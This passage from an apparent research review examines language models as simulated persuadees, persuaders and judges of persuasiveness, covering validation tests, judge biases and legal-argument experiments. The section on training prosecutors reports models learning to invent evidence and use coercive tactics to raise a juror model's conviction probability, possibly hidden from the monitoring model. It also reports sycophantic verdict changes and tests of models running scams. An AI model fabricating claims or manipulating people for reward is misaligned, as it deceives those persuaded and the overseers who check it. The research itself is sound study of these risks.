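1. GPT-5.4 mini splits the message into at most five separate claims. For each one, it records which beliefs the claim bears on, how relevant it is to them, whether it helps the persuader's case, and how far it relies on reasoning, emotion or credibility. If the message contains no arguments, the list is empty.
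2. A program updates the probabilities in the network. A claim counts for more if it is relevant and if its style suits this persuadee, who may respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority.
3. GPT-5.4 mini puts the new state into words, conceding some points and disputing others, and the conversation continues.

The second step multiplies the odds of a belief by a number that depends on the claim:

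force = (strength / 3) × relevance

direction = 2 × (support − 0.5)

multiplier = 1 + force × direction, for a claim that helps the persuader

Strength is how rhetorically effective the claim is for this persuadee, and support runs from 0 for a claim that works against the persuader to 1 for one that fully helps. A claim that helps the persuader's case multiplies the odds of the belief, and one that hurts it divides them. Suppose a claim has a strength of 1, a relevance of 0.9 and a support of 0.9. Its force is then 0.3 and its direction 0.8, which gives a multiplier of 1.24. A belief held at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1, so it moves to 1.24 to 1, or 55 per cent. If the claim under debate has a 66 per cent chance of being true when this belief is true and 34 per cent when it is false, agreement with that claim rises only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

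Gemini 3 Flash proposed the beliefs in the network and the links between them, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult was to hold each combination of beliefs. The network applies its rules consistently, but none of its probabilities come from surveys of people.

### Testing the simulated persuadees

Moore and colleagues compared the Bayesian network with two simpler simulated persuadees. One was a plain model instructed to reply as the participant and report its agreement. The other was also given the list of linked beliefs, but no rules for updating them.

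| Test | People | Bayesian network | Plain model | Model shown the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | Not tested | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement with an empty persuader | Not tested | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Rank of the empty persuader out of six | Not tested | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Replay error | 0.1507 | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 |

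To measure the gap between arguing for and against a claim, the researchers ran conversations in pairs. In one, the persuadee started out opposed and the persuader argued for the claim. In the other, the persuadee started equally far in favour and the persuader argued against it. The gap is the difference in how far the persuadee moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that was shown the beliefs moved by 0.92 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the vote, and not at all when GPT-5 argued that they shouldn't.

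The empty persuader repeated one sentence every turn, saying either that the claim was true or that it was false. The Bayesian network moved less in response to this sentence than to GPT-5's arguments, while the other two simulated persuadees moved more. In one case about internet censorship, the plain model moved by 0.003 in response to GPT-5 and by 0.89 in response to the repeated sentence. The researchers also ranked the empty persuader alongside five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The empty persuader beat four of the five when the plain model was the persuadee, but came last when the Bayesian network was.

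The Bayesian network looks much better in these results, but the evidence that it resembles people is weaker than the table makes it appear. The human-likeness scores came from GPT-5.4, which is closely related to the model that wrote the network's replies. A simulation can't be more human than people are, so its score of 81.3, against 80.0 for people, presumably means that it matches what GPT-5.4 rates as human slightly better. GPT-5.4 also scored 50 conversations of each kind, but the standard human group had only 32, so some human conversations presumably counted more than once.

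The network resists the empty persuader largely because of its design. Its first step looks for arguments, and a bare assertion gives it little or nothing to pass on. People probably wouldn't be moved much by one sentence repeated four times either, but Moore and colleagues didn't test this on people. They also didn't measure the for-and-against gap in people, who may also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. A persuadee that hardly moved would do well on this measure, whether or not it resembled a person.

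The replay test is the only one that compares the simulations with what particular people ended up believing. Moore and colleagues started each simulated persuadee from a participant's reported beliefs, ran the conversation, and compared the outcome with that of a different participant who had started from similar beliefs. The best and worst simulations differ by 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. They treat the result as a pilot.

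All three simulations also had smaller errors than the human comparison, which used one participant's outcome to predict another's. This doesn't mean that they capture how people behave. Suppose half of all people move by 4 points and half by 44. A simulation that moved by 4 or 44 points at random, with equal probability, would be wrong by 40 points half of the time and exactly right the other half, for an average error of 20. A simulation that always moved by 24 points would have the same average error, even though no real person moves by that amount.

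The experiments do show that the choice of simulated persuadee matters, because the three simulations rank the same six persuaders differently. The rankings can't all hold for people, and finding out which is closest would require testing those six persuaders on human participants.

### Other comparisons with people

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, tested the same persuaders on simulated and human persuadees. Each persuader played a fire-service operator trying to convince a resident to flee a wildfire. One used a plain prompt, another looked up examples from earlier rescue dialogues, and the third, DiPS, had learned from recorded dialogues which persuasive style to use at each turn. GPT-4o mini played the simulated residents, and human participants played the same characters.

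| Persuader | Simulated residents convinced (%) | Human players convinced (%) | Revised simulated residents convinced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 81 | 74 | 88 |
| Retrieved examples | 78 | 68 | 78 |
| DiPS | 63 | 79 | 92 |

The persuaders convinced 74 per cent of residents overall in both the original simulation and the human version, but DiPS came last with simulated residents and first with people. Checking only the overall average would have made the simulation seem accurate.

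The samples are too small for the exact ranking to mean much. With human players, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the plain prompt in 42. The participants were also playing characters and did not face a real fire or the loss of a home. The conversations do suggest that the simulation lacked people who behaved unexpectedly. The operators convinced 77 to 84 per cent of participants who behaved as expected in the scenario, but only 47 to 60 per cent of those who made new demands or otherwise departed from it.

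Zhang and colleagues then revised the simulated residents, for example by making the van driver refuse to leave without a definite transport plan. The new simulation ranked the persuaders in the same order as the human players had. However, the researchers already knew the human results when they made the revisions, and they improved DiPS's instructions at the same time. The revision shows that a simulation can be adjusted to fit a known result, but testing whether it can predict an unknown one would require a new set of persuaders.

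Models also match people poorly on individual changes of mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people explain an opinion and publicly mark replies that change it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models took the poster's role and decided separately whether each reply would change their view. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 59 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Its kappa was 0.178, compared with 0.079 for GPT-4o mini.

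A model that sees only a post knows little about its author. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well another person would have predicted the poster's reaction, so some of these errors may come from the difficulty of the task. But the errors also have a pattern. Long replies and links to sources made persuasion more likely for both people and models, while replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Models also gave more weight than people did to appeals to credibility, which went with less persuasion in the data from Moore and colleagues. That comparison is loose because Chen and colleagues' definition of credibility, unlike Moore and colleagues', includes references to outside authorities.

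A small change in the instructions could also change whether a model appeared gullible or stubborn. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted a reply in 38 per cent of its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8 per cent. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it wrongly accepted a reply in 9 per cent and wrongly rejected one in 38 per cent.

Models do better at predicting averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.94 with the average effects measured in people. This is encouraging for choosing which of several messages will work best on a large group. It is compatible with the Reddit result, because individual quirks cancel out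 in an average. But correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, so the predictions could all be double the true effects and still have a correlation of 1. Survey experiments also typically show everyone in a group the same text, whereas a persuader in conversation adapts to each reply.

Another favourable result comes from historical court records. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, simulated decisions at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Instead of describing a judge's personality to the model, they gave it an equation for how the judge weighs evidence. One of their equations, written for the odds of guilt, is:

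new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If the odds of guilt are 1 to 4 and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, the new odds are even. A judge with a β of 0.5 underreacts, so the same evidence only doubles the odds, to 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance of guilt.

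The researchers estimated these values for 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. For stronger models, prompts with the fitted equation matched the real verdicts about 4.7 to 9.1 per cent better than prompts that described a personality. Some of this advantage may come from the fitting, since they estimated the values from verdicts in the same sessions. The result still supports Moore and colleagues' general approach of giving a simulated persuadee explicit rules for changing its beliefs, although a verdict in a historical trial is very different from a change of opinion in a chat.

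### Training persuaders on simulated persuadees

An inaccurate simulation does more damage when researchers use it to train a persuader. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many messages, receives a score for each result, and becomes more likely to produce messages that score well. This can require many thousands of conversations, so researchers often use simulated persuadees. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses them to reduce its need for human data, but warns that simulated users can be biased, drift from their assigned behaviour, and react to the wording of their prompts. If repeating a sentence persuades the simulated persuadee, training will tend to produce a persuader that repeats itself.

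*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training on *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender decides in advance what it will reveal in each situation. A receiver who knows this policy then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses what to do.

Suppose 20 per cent of a dealer's used cars are good, and a buyer will take any car that is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. If the dealer reveals everything, 20 per cent of the cars sell. If the dealer instead commits to a test that passes every good car and a quarter of the bad ones, 40 per cent of the cars pass. Half of these are good, so the buyer takes them all, and the dealer sells twice as many cars without lying.

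The buyer's average belief hasn't changed, however. The buyer's belief is 50 per cent for cars that pass and zero for the rest, which averages to the original 20 per cent. The average stays the same for any receiver that follows Bayes' rule and knows the sender's policy, so the sender can gain only by moving beliefs across a threshold at which the receiver acts differently. Cheng and You measured agreement on a seven-point scale, which has no single such threshold. A strictly Bayesian receiver would probably have shown little average change on it, so the large shifts in some of their results seem to reflect how language models respond to arguments more than they reflect the theory. Cheng and You acknowledge that their receivers aren't perfectly rational.

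The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to raise the agreement of Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed unchanged. They also tested the trained persuader on two other models. The table gives the average rise in agreement over three rounds of conversation for the persuader trained with PPO, one of their two training methods.

| Persuadee | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
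| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Because the trained persuader also did better with Mistral and Qwen, Cheng and You conclude that it hadn't simply learned to exploit Llama. But replacing Llama with Mistral raised the untrained persuader's score by 1.13 points, far more than the 0.17 points that training added. The transfer is also weak evidence about people. Chen and colleagues found that models' judgments of what is persuasive match one another considerably more than they match people's, so a trick that works on three models may exploit something all three share. The same reservation applies to *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which reports that a trained persuader also works on persuadee models that weren't used in its training.

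Cheng and You recruited 45 people, who read 149 transcripts and judged whether Llama's changes of position were reasonable. On the whole, the readers found the changes reasonable. But nobody tried to persuade these readers, and a person can find a change of position reasonable even if they would not have made it themselves.

Varying the persuadee can make a persuader less dependent on a single simulation. Cheng and colleagues trained small persuaders against a mixture of simulated decision-makers, some of which held to their first impression or overreacted to evidence. These persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian decision-makers. The advantage held when GPT-5 mini was the persuadee, but that test also measured a model's beliefs rather than a person's.

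Training can also change how a model persuades. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in Old Bailey cases. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutors' reward was the rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether a prosecutor had made something up.

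A stubborn juror began with a 10 per cent chance of convicting. Training increased the average rise in that chance from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. It also increased the number of invented claims from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutors invented more claims with the stubborn juror than with a neutral one. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so dishonesty wasn't the only way to succeed, but the reward didn't distinguish logical arguments from invented claims.

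Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models their own invented claims and asked whether the claims were true of the case. The models became worse at recognising their fabrications as training went on. Teaching them to do so brought their accuracy close to perfect, but they still used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before.

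A simulated juror that copied people more accurately might still reward fabrication. In the Hackenburg experiments, people were bad at noticing false claims, which had about the same association with persuasion as true ones.

Wei and colleagues had more success with a penalty for each dishonest or coercive tactic. It cut the number of such tactics by 57 per cent for the smaller prosecutor and 55 per cent for the larger one, but their persuasiveness rose by only 27 and 26 per cent, compared with about 76 and 132 per cent under the original reward. Training the models first on honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini gave a better compromise, with 72 and 61 per cent fewer such tactics and gains in persuasiveness of 31 and 49 per cent. The model that played the juror also decided which tactics to penalise and counted them afterwards, so these figures would not include any dishonesty that the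 prosecutors had learned to hide from it.

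## The model as judge of persuasiveness

Judging takes the least effort to set up of the three roles a model can play in a persuasion experiment, since the judge may need only a single text and no persuadee has to respond. Published checks of model judges have produced very different results, and much of the difference comes from what each judge had to predict. In one check, GPT-4o did little better than chance. In another, it agreed fairly well with people, and in a third, a DeepSeek model was almost always right.

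### Choosing between two texts

In the simplest design, the judge reads two arguments and picks the more persuasive one. Researchers can then work out a persuader's win rate, the share of comparisons that its texts win.

The judge's choice can depend heavily on which text comes first. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of replies from the same r/changemyview thread. Only one reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind. The table shows how often each judge picked the successful reply.

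| Judge | Successful reply first (%) | Successful reply second (%) | Random order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 82 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31 | 85 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38 | 78 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35 | 84 | 60 |

All four judges favoured whichever reply came second. Gemma's accuracy differed by 54 percentage points between the two orders, so its choice must have depended on the order in at least 54 per cent of pairs.

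Putting the texts in random order stops this bias from favouring one persuader overall, but the bias still affects every verdict. A better method is to show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. If the judge picks the same text both times, that text wins, and if it picks the same position, the result is a tie.

The same method works when the judge gives a number. If text A is better than text B by d points, and the judge adds b points to whichever text comes second, A's lead is d − b when A comes first and d + b when it comes second. The average is d. For example, if A leads by 0.2 points in one order and 1.0 in the other, its corrected lead is 0.6. The correction is exact only if the bonus for coming second is the same in both orders.

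### Rubrics, trained scorers and probes

Scoring each text or conversation separately avoids the problem of order. The judge usually follows a rubric that describes what each score means. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate conversations in which four models pursued unethical goals, such as financial scams, with simulated people who had different weaknesses. The scale ran from 1, for minimal effectiveness, to 5. Average scores ranged from 2.66 for Qwen2.5-7B to 3.78 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself.

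The rubric used a single score for both how far the persuader changed the other party's belief and how persuasive its messages were. A persuader could therefore score 3 for strong messages that didn't change the belief, or for clumsy messages that did. Liu and colleagues also used Claude to identify unethical tactics in the conversations, and human checkers found 92.6 per cent of those assessments correct. This is evidence that Claude can recognise such tactics, but the figure doesn't cover the effectiveness scores.

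Amalie Brogaard Pauli and colleagues collected human judgements of which text in a pair was more persuasive, and trained a small language model on them to score persuasiveness. Dementaviciute and colleagues used this scorer in one of their nine tests, in which fifteen models rewrote 230 human-written texts to make them more persuasive. The scorer compared the rewrites with the originals in both orders. When the researchers repeated part of the test, the two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that higher-scoring texts would change more minds.

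What a model trained to score persuasiveness learns depends on where its examples come from. Bozdag and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 10,000 pairs of arguments, each made up of an argument and a version meant to be more persuasive. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the second version the higher score. When they tested it on arguments whose effects on readers Anthropic had measured, it picked the more effective one only 47 per cent of the time. It had learned to recognise what GPT-4o mini does when told to be more persuasive, which did not predict which arguments persuade people.

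A *probe* uses a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. When a model reads a conversation, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. Researchers collect these lists for many conversations whose outcomes they know, and fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome:

probability of persuasion = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the list, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The probability is 50 per cent when w·h + b is 0 and 88 per cent when it is 2. A probe can give a reading after every message without interrupting the conversation to ask a question. It can also pick up information that the model has but doesn't use in its answers. But researchers need access to the model's internals, and any flaws in the outcomes used to train the probe will affect its readings. If longer conversations happened to succeed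 more often in the training data, the probe may simply measure length.

### Predicting a change, sharing an opinion, reading a reaction

Bozdag and colleagues obtained the near-chance result using arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment. They paired arguments about the same claim, one of which had moved readers more than the other, and showed the judges each pair in random order. GPT-4o picked the argument that had moved readers more 54.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 51.6 per cent, and Llama-3-70B 49.3 per cent.

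GPT-4o did much better in the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues. In one of their tests, a model had to explain why one of two debate arguments was better, and the judge compared this rationale with one written by GPT-4. To validate the judge, they used 211 human verdicts on such rationales from an earlier study. GPT-4o matched 77 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.62.

By these figures, about 40 per cent of the verdicts would have matched by chance, probably because ties were possible. In the test by Bozdag and colleagues, chance was 50 per cent, so GPT-4o's 54.6 per cent corresponds to a kappa of only 0.09. The different ways of counting therefore don't explain the gap between the two results. The choice of judge also matters, since GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the earlier study, reached a kappa of only 0.46 on the same human verdicts.

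*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest agreement. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave conversations from r/changemyview separate scores from 1 to 9 for the quality of the arguments, how well they suited the poster, and their effect on the poster's view. The researchers compared these scores with the poster's own record of whether their view had changed.

The measure of agreement was AUC, the probability that the judge gave a higher score to a random conversation that changed the poster's mind than to a random one that didn't. Ties count as half, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The effect score reached 96 per cent, the quality score 77 and the score for suiting the poster 75.

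But the researchers had instructed the judge to infer the effect from the poster's replies. A poster whose view has changed will usually say so, and the judge only had to recognise it. When the researchers replaced the poster's last reply with one written by a model playing the poster, the AUC fell to 67 per cent. Without a profile of the poster, it fell to 60.5 per cent. This was mainly a test of the simulated poster, but it also shows how much the judge had relied on the real reply.

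| Judge | What it read | What it had to match | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bozdag and colleagues | Two arguments | Which one had moved readers more | 54.6% correct | 50% |
| GPT-4o, Dementaviciute and colleagues | Two rationales | People's opinion of which was better | 77% agreement | About 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Han and colleagues | A conversation with the poster's replies | Whether the poster's view had changed | AUC of 96% | 50% |

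The first judge had to predict a reaction, the second had to match people's opinion of a text, and the third could read the reaction. Similarly, in a single paper, GPT-4o was close to chance at predicting which argument had moved readers but could usually tell a model persuadee's rating from its final message.

O'Keefe found a similar weakness in people, so a judge model could match human opinions perfectly and still fail to predict whether people change their minds.

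A judge that scores persuasiveness from reactions is also limited by how realistic those reactions are. In the main test by Han and colleagues, the persuaders talked to DeepSeek-V3.2 playing a person. The researchers had added a line to each debate profile saying that this person held firmly to their views, so the effect scores partly reflect that line. In a small check, five people held 50 conversations with one persuader, which then talked to simulated versions of the same people. As with other simulated persuadees, the average was more accurate than the individual cases. The persuader's average effect score was 4.94 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, but the correlation between matching conversations was only 0.45.

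### Small differences and noisy labels

The near-chance result has two other possible explanations. The first is that the arguments in each pair were about equally effective, so there was little for a judge to detect. Bozdag and colleagues checked this by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. Llama-3-70B improved from 49.3 to 55.2 per cent and GPT-4o mini from 51.6 to 54.7, so small differences between arguments may have made judging harder for these two models. GPT-4o, the best judge, improved only from 54.6 to 55.4.

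The other explanation is that the labels were wrong. Most readers in Anthropic's experiment kept their rating or moved by one point, so chance could easily have decided which argument in a pair got the higher score. If q is the share of pairs with the right label and p is how often the judge picks the truly more persuasive argument, then:

measured accuracy = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The second term covers pairs where the judge and the label are both wrong and so count as agreeing. If 70 per cent of the labels were right, a measured accuracy of 54.6 per cent would mean that GPT-4o was actually right 61.5 per cent of the time. If GPT-4o was actually right 75 per cent of the time, the same measured accuracy would mean that only 59 per cent of the labels were right, which is barely better than random labelling.

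Noise in the labels probably hides some of GPT-4o's ability, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Labels should be more reliable for pairs with large differences, yet GPT-4o hardly did better on those pairs. However, a large difference between coarse ratings can be partly luck, so this check isn't decisive. A stronger test would collect both kinds of label for the same texts, with some people saying which text they found more persuasive and others rating the claim before and after reading.

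Human opinions of arguments are noisy too. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) describes two problems for both human and model judges: argument quality covers many things, and people perceive it differently. An earlier survey distinguished 15 notions of argument quality, from logical soundness to rhetorical effect. Even law graduates agree little about how good arguments are, so no judge could match every human verdict.

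### Scoring one strategy at a time

A judge might do better if it looked for specific features of a text. Labruna and colleagues had models examine each Reddit reply for six persuasion strategies: attacking someone's reputation, distracting from the subject, using loaded wording, oversimplifying, justifying a statement with reasons, and calling on the reader to act. For each strategy, the model wrote an analysis and then scored the reply from 1 to 10.

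The researchers combined the six scores in two ways. In the first, they averaged each reply's scores and predicted that the reply with the higher average had succeeded. In the second, they trained a small classifier on 2,746 other pairs to predict the successful reply from both replies' scores, their averages and two measures of how much the scores varied. The table shows accuracy on 807 test pairs.

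| What the judge did | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the reply alone | 56.7 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Also saw the original post | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 59.0 |
| Averaged six strategy scores | 60.7 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Used the trained classifier | 61.3 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 |

Seeing the post helped every judge, because whether a reply persuades depends on what the poster believes. Adding the strategies raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash their average was less accurate than a plain score given with the post. With 807 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The classifier also had an advantage unrelated to the strategies, since only it was trained on real outcomes.

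A control provides better evidence that the strategies help. In this control, the judges wrote six general analyses from equally long prompts and averaged the six scores. Averaging the strategy scores beat the control by 3 to 5 points with three of the four models tested, and by 0.1 points with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Asking about strategies therefore seems to help a little, beyond the effect of making the judge read and write more.

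However, the scores don't show which strategies work. With every model, successful replies scored higher on all six strategies, including distraction and attacks on reputation. The scoring prompt asked how persuasive the whole reply was, so a high score on the distraction question doesn't mean the reply distracted anyone.

Labruna and colleagues also compared the strategy scores with human labels on 536 news articles. They turned each score into a yes or no using the cut-off that worked best on a separate set of articles. For loaded wording, the best cut-off for three of the four models was zero. Scores start at 1, so the method marked every article as containing loaded wording, which was correct for 91 per cent of them. Agreement with human labels can therefore be high because a feature is common, even if the model has no skill at recognising it.

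The hardest test was to predict how much people had given to charity after a conversation. The researchers hid the replies of the person being asked, so that the judge couldn't read the answer there. They measured the predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

The strategy-based method predicted donations less accurately than guessing the average every time, scoring −0.19 on a scale where guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Models that named an amount directly did much worse, with typical errors of $98 to $156, compared with $4.63 for the strategy-based method.

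The method looked much better on Anthropic's data, where it predicted a reader's final rating with an R² of 0.81. But it was given the reader's first rating, and most readers barely changed their rating. The researchers compared the method with two simple prompts but not with a rule that always predicts no change, so it is unclear how much the strategy scores contributed.

All these judges date from 2024 and 2025. The closest evidence for a newer model comes from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 was 59 per cent accurate when simulating a Reddit poster. That task differs from judging as an observer, but the result does not suggest that newer models can easily predict changes of mind.

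### Length and model family

Judges can favour longer texts, and this is sometimes justified. In the Hackenburg experiments, longer messages, which contained more factual claims, moved people further. A judge that scores such messages higher for their content is responding to something that persuades, unlike one whose scores rise with meaningless padding. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that length partly predicts the human choices used to train Pauli and colleagues' scorer. When they removed the effect of length from its scores, the new ranking of the fifteen models correlated at 0.93 with the old one. Length therefore explains little of that ranking, though the scorer could still favour long texts in other settings.

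A judge may also prefer text from its own model or from related ones. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first, 0.11 points ahead of GPT-4o, although it scored GPT-4o higher with gullible and anxious characters. Without scores from people or an unrelated judge, the small lead could reflect either skill or bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also both judge and contestant in the experiment by Han and colleagues, but it came eighth of ten on average effect, so a strong preference for itself seems unlikely there.

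Dementaviciute and colleagues reduced this risk by using a judge, GPT-4o, that wasn't one of the persuaders. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the judging on three tests. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.97 for the rationales and 0.99 for a game in which the persuader has to make its partner say a secret word without noticing. The correlation was only 0.73 for a 1 to 5 effectiveness rating adapted from Liu and colleagues, so the choice of judge mattered most for that test. Agreement between judges on the same test doesn't mean that different tests rank models alike.

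Judges can also disagree when they follow identical instructions. Labruna and colleagues compared their models' strategy scores and found kappas from 0.10 to 0.55, with o3 generally giving lower scores than the others. An average score of 6 from one judge therefore can't be compared directly with a 6 from another. The wording of a text can also sway a judge's score even when the argument stays the same.

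### Arguing well and judging arguments

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) examines the gap between models' ability to write persuasive arguments and their ability to recognise them. In informal debates between people and models, the models kept up coherent arguments and swayed both their opponents and the audience. But when tested on the same debates, they failed to show that they understood the quality of the arguments or could tell whether a claim had supporting premises.

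A model that persuades well may still be a poor judge of persuasiveness. Many people speak a language fluently without being able to explain its grammar, and a model can similarly write persuasive text without being able to say why it works. In the experiments by Bozdag and colleagues, GPT-4o was among the most effective persuaders of other models but performed close to chance as a judge.

Understanding argument quality and predicting persuasion are also separate abilities, because readers may be unmoved by a sound argument or convinced by a weak one. Han and colleagues found that most persuaders scored above 7 out of 9 for quality, while their effect scores ranged from about 3 to 6. The two scores still tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.75 across models and kinds of conversation. But the same judge gave both scores after reading the same transcript, so seeing the persuadee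 give in may have led it to rate the arguments more highly.

Human observers can mistake fluency for good argument too. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, the models ranked higher with people than under formal rules, and the gap was wider for versions that looked up information or combined several models. Training a judge on such human rankings would make it reward the same fluency. However, de Wynter and Yuan found that people judged arguments more critically when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved, so human verdicts used to check a judge can depend on whether the raters knew who had written the text.

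## Experiments with three or more parties

Experiments with three or more parties reproduce common situations that a conversation between one persuader and one persuadee leaves out. A court hears both sides before it decides, people who are unsure often look at whether others are convinced, and committee members all try to persuade each other. A model that seems hard to persuade in one kind of experiment can be easy to persuade in another.

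### Two advocates and a judge

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models as judges in legal disputes. They wanted cases without an obvious answer, so they chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and named the winner. The experiment used 20 judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning, and ran 24,000 trials.

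Suttle and Lillis couldn't count right answers, because experts disagree about these cases. Instead, they measured how much the verdict depended on which model had written the arguments. Chance decided which side each advocate took, so if the arguments made no difference, every advocate would win about half of its cases. For two advocates, the measure is:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the other wins 25, the judge's persuadability is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate wins every case.

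GPT-5.1 was the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest. In the most one-sided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. Across all six pairings, the average was between 58 and 70 per cent. The formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so with about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 54 per cent. The lowest average, 58 per cent, is therefore only about 4 points above chance.

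The stronger advocates' advantage probably came partly from the content of their arguments, not just the wording. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. GPT-5.1 also based its main argument on the text of the law more than twice as often as GPT-4o did, and such arguments tended to win. But this may be because a side that can rely on the text tends to have a strong case anyway.

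### Firm judges and random ones

A judge can have a low persuadability score because it keeps to its own view of the case, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and decides more or less at random. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis repeated some trials with the two sides in the opposite order. They also ran a two-party version, in which the judge decided a case without any arguments and then read one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the other side. In half of this test, the conversation included the judge's own earlier verdict. The table gives results for five of the judges, in per cent.

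| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most one-sided pairing | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Verdicts changed by one argument, earlier verdict hidden | Verdicts changed by one argument, earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 73 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
| Magistral Small | 72 | 38 | 86 | 92 |
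| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

GPT-5 nano appears the hardest to persuade with two advocates because it seems to accept whatever it reads, so opposing arguments cancel out. Swapping the order of the arguments changed 58 per cent of its verdicts, while random verdicts would have changed about half the time. A single argument persuaded it most of the time. GPT-5.1 and Magistral Small have the same score with two advocates, but when given only one side, GPT-5.1 usually kept its verdict and Magistral rarely did.

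Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when it could see its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, since the new argument then looks like a user's objection to the model's answer. In a three-party test, two advocates disagree and there is no single user to please, so the test can measure a judge's response to arguments with less interference from sycophancy. A two-party test instead shows whether the judge has a view of its own to defend.

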